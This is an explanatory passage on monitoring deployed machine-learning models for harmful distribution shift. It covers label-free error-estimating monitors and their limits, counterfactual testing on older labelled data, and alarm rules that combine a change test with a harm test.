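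The estimates can be rough because they only have to separate large errors from small ones. In the largest test, the researchers trained a model on 2014 census data from each US state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful changes, on average about 430 steps after the change, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average estimated error instead detected 1% of harmful changes.

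The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of low-error cases the monitor wrongly flags does not rise after deployment. New inputs that look difficult but are easy for the model would violate this assumption. The method can also miss harm, because the second model can recognise only the kinds of error in its training data. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, a monitor without labels can't detect the change, because the data it receives is the same as before.

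Another approach is to reproduce observed changes on an older labelled dataset and measure how the model performs there. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They treat changes in the population separately from faults in the data pipeline, because either can cause the same shift in a column of numbers. In tests with simulated faults, this separation generally improved the estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

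A monitor can also require evidence of both change and harm before raising an alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes such a rule for models that make predictions from tables of data. While nothing has changed, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the lower of the two tests' rates, even if the tests are correlated. After a harmless change, no fixed bound on the false-alarm rate is possible, but the harm test can only remove alarms that the change test would have raised. However, the rule misses any harm that the change test doesn't detect, which the paper describes as possible but rare.
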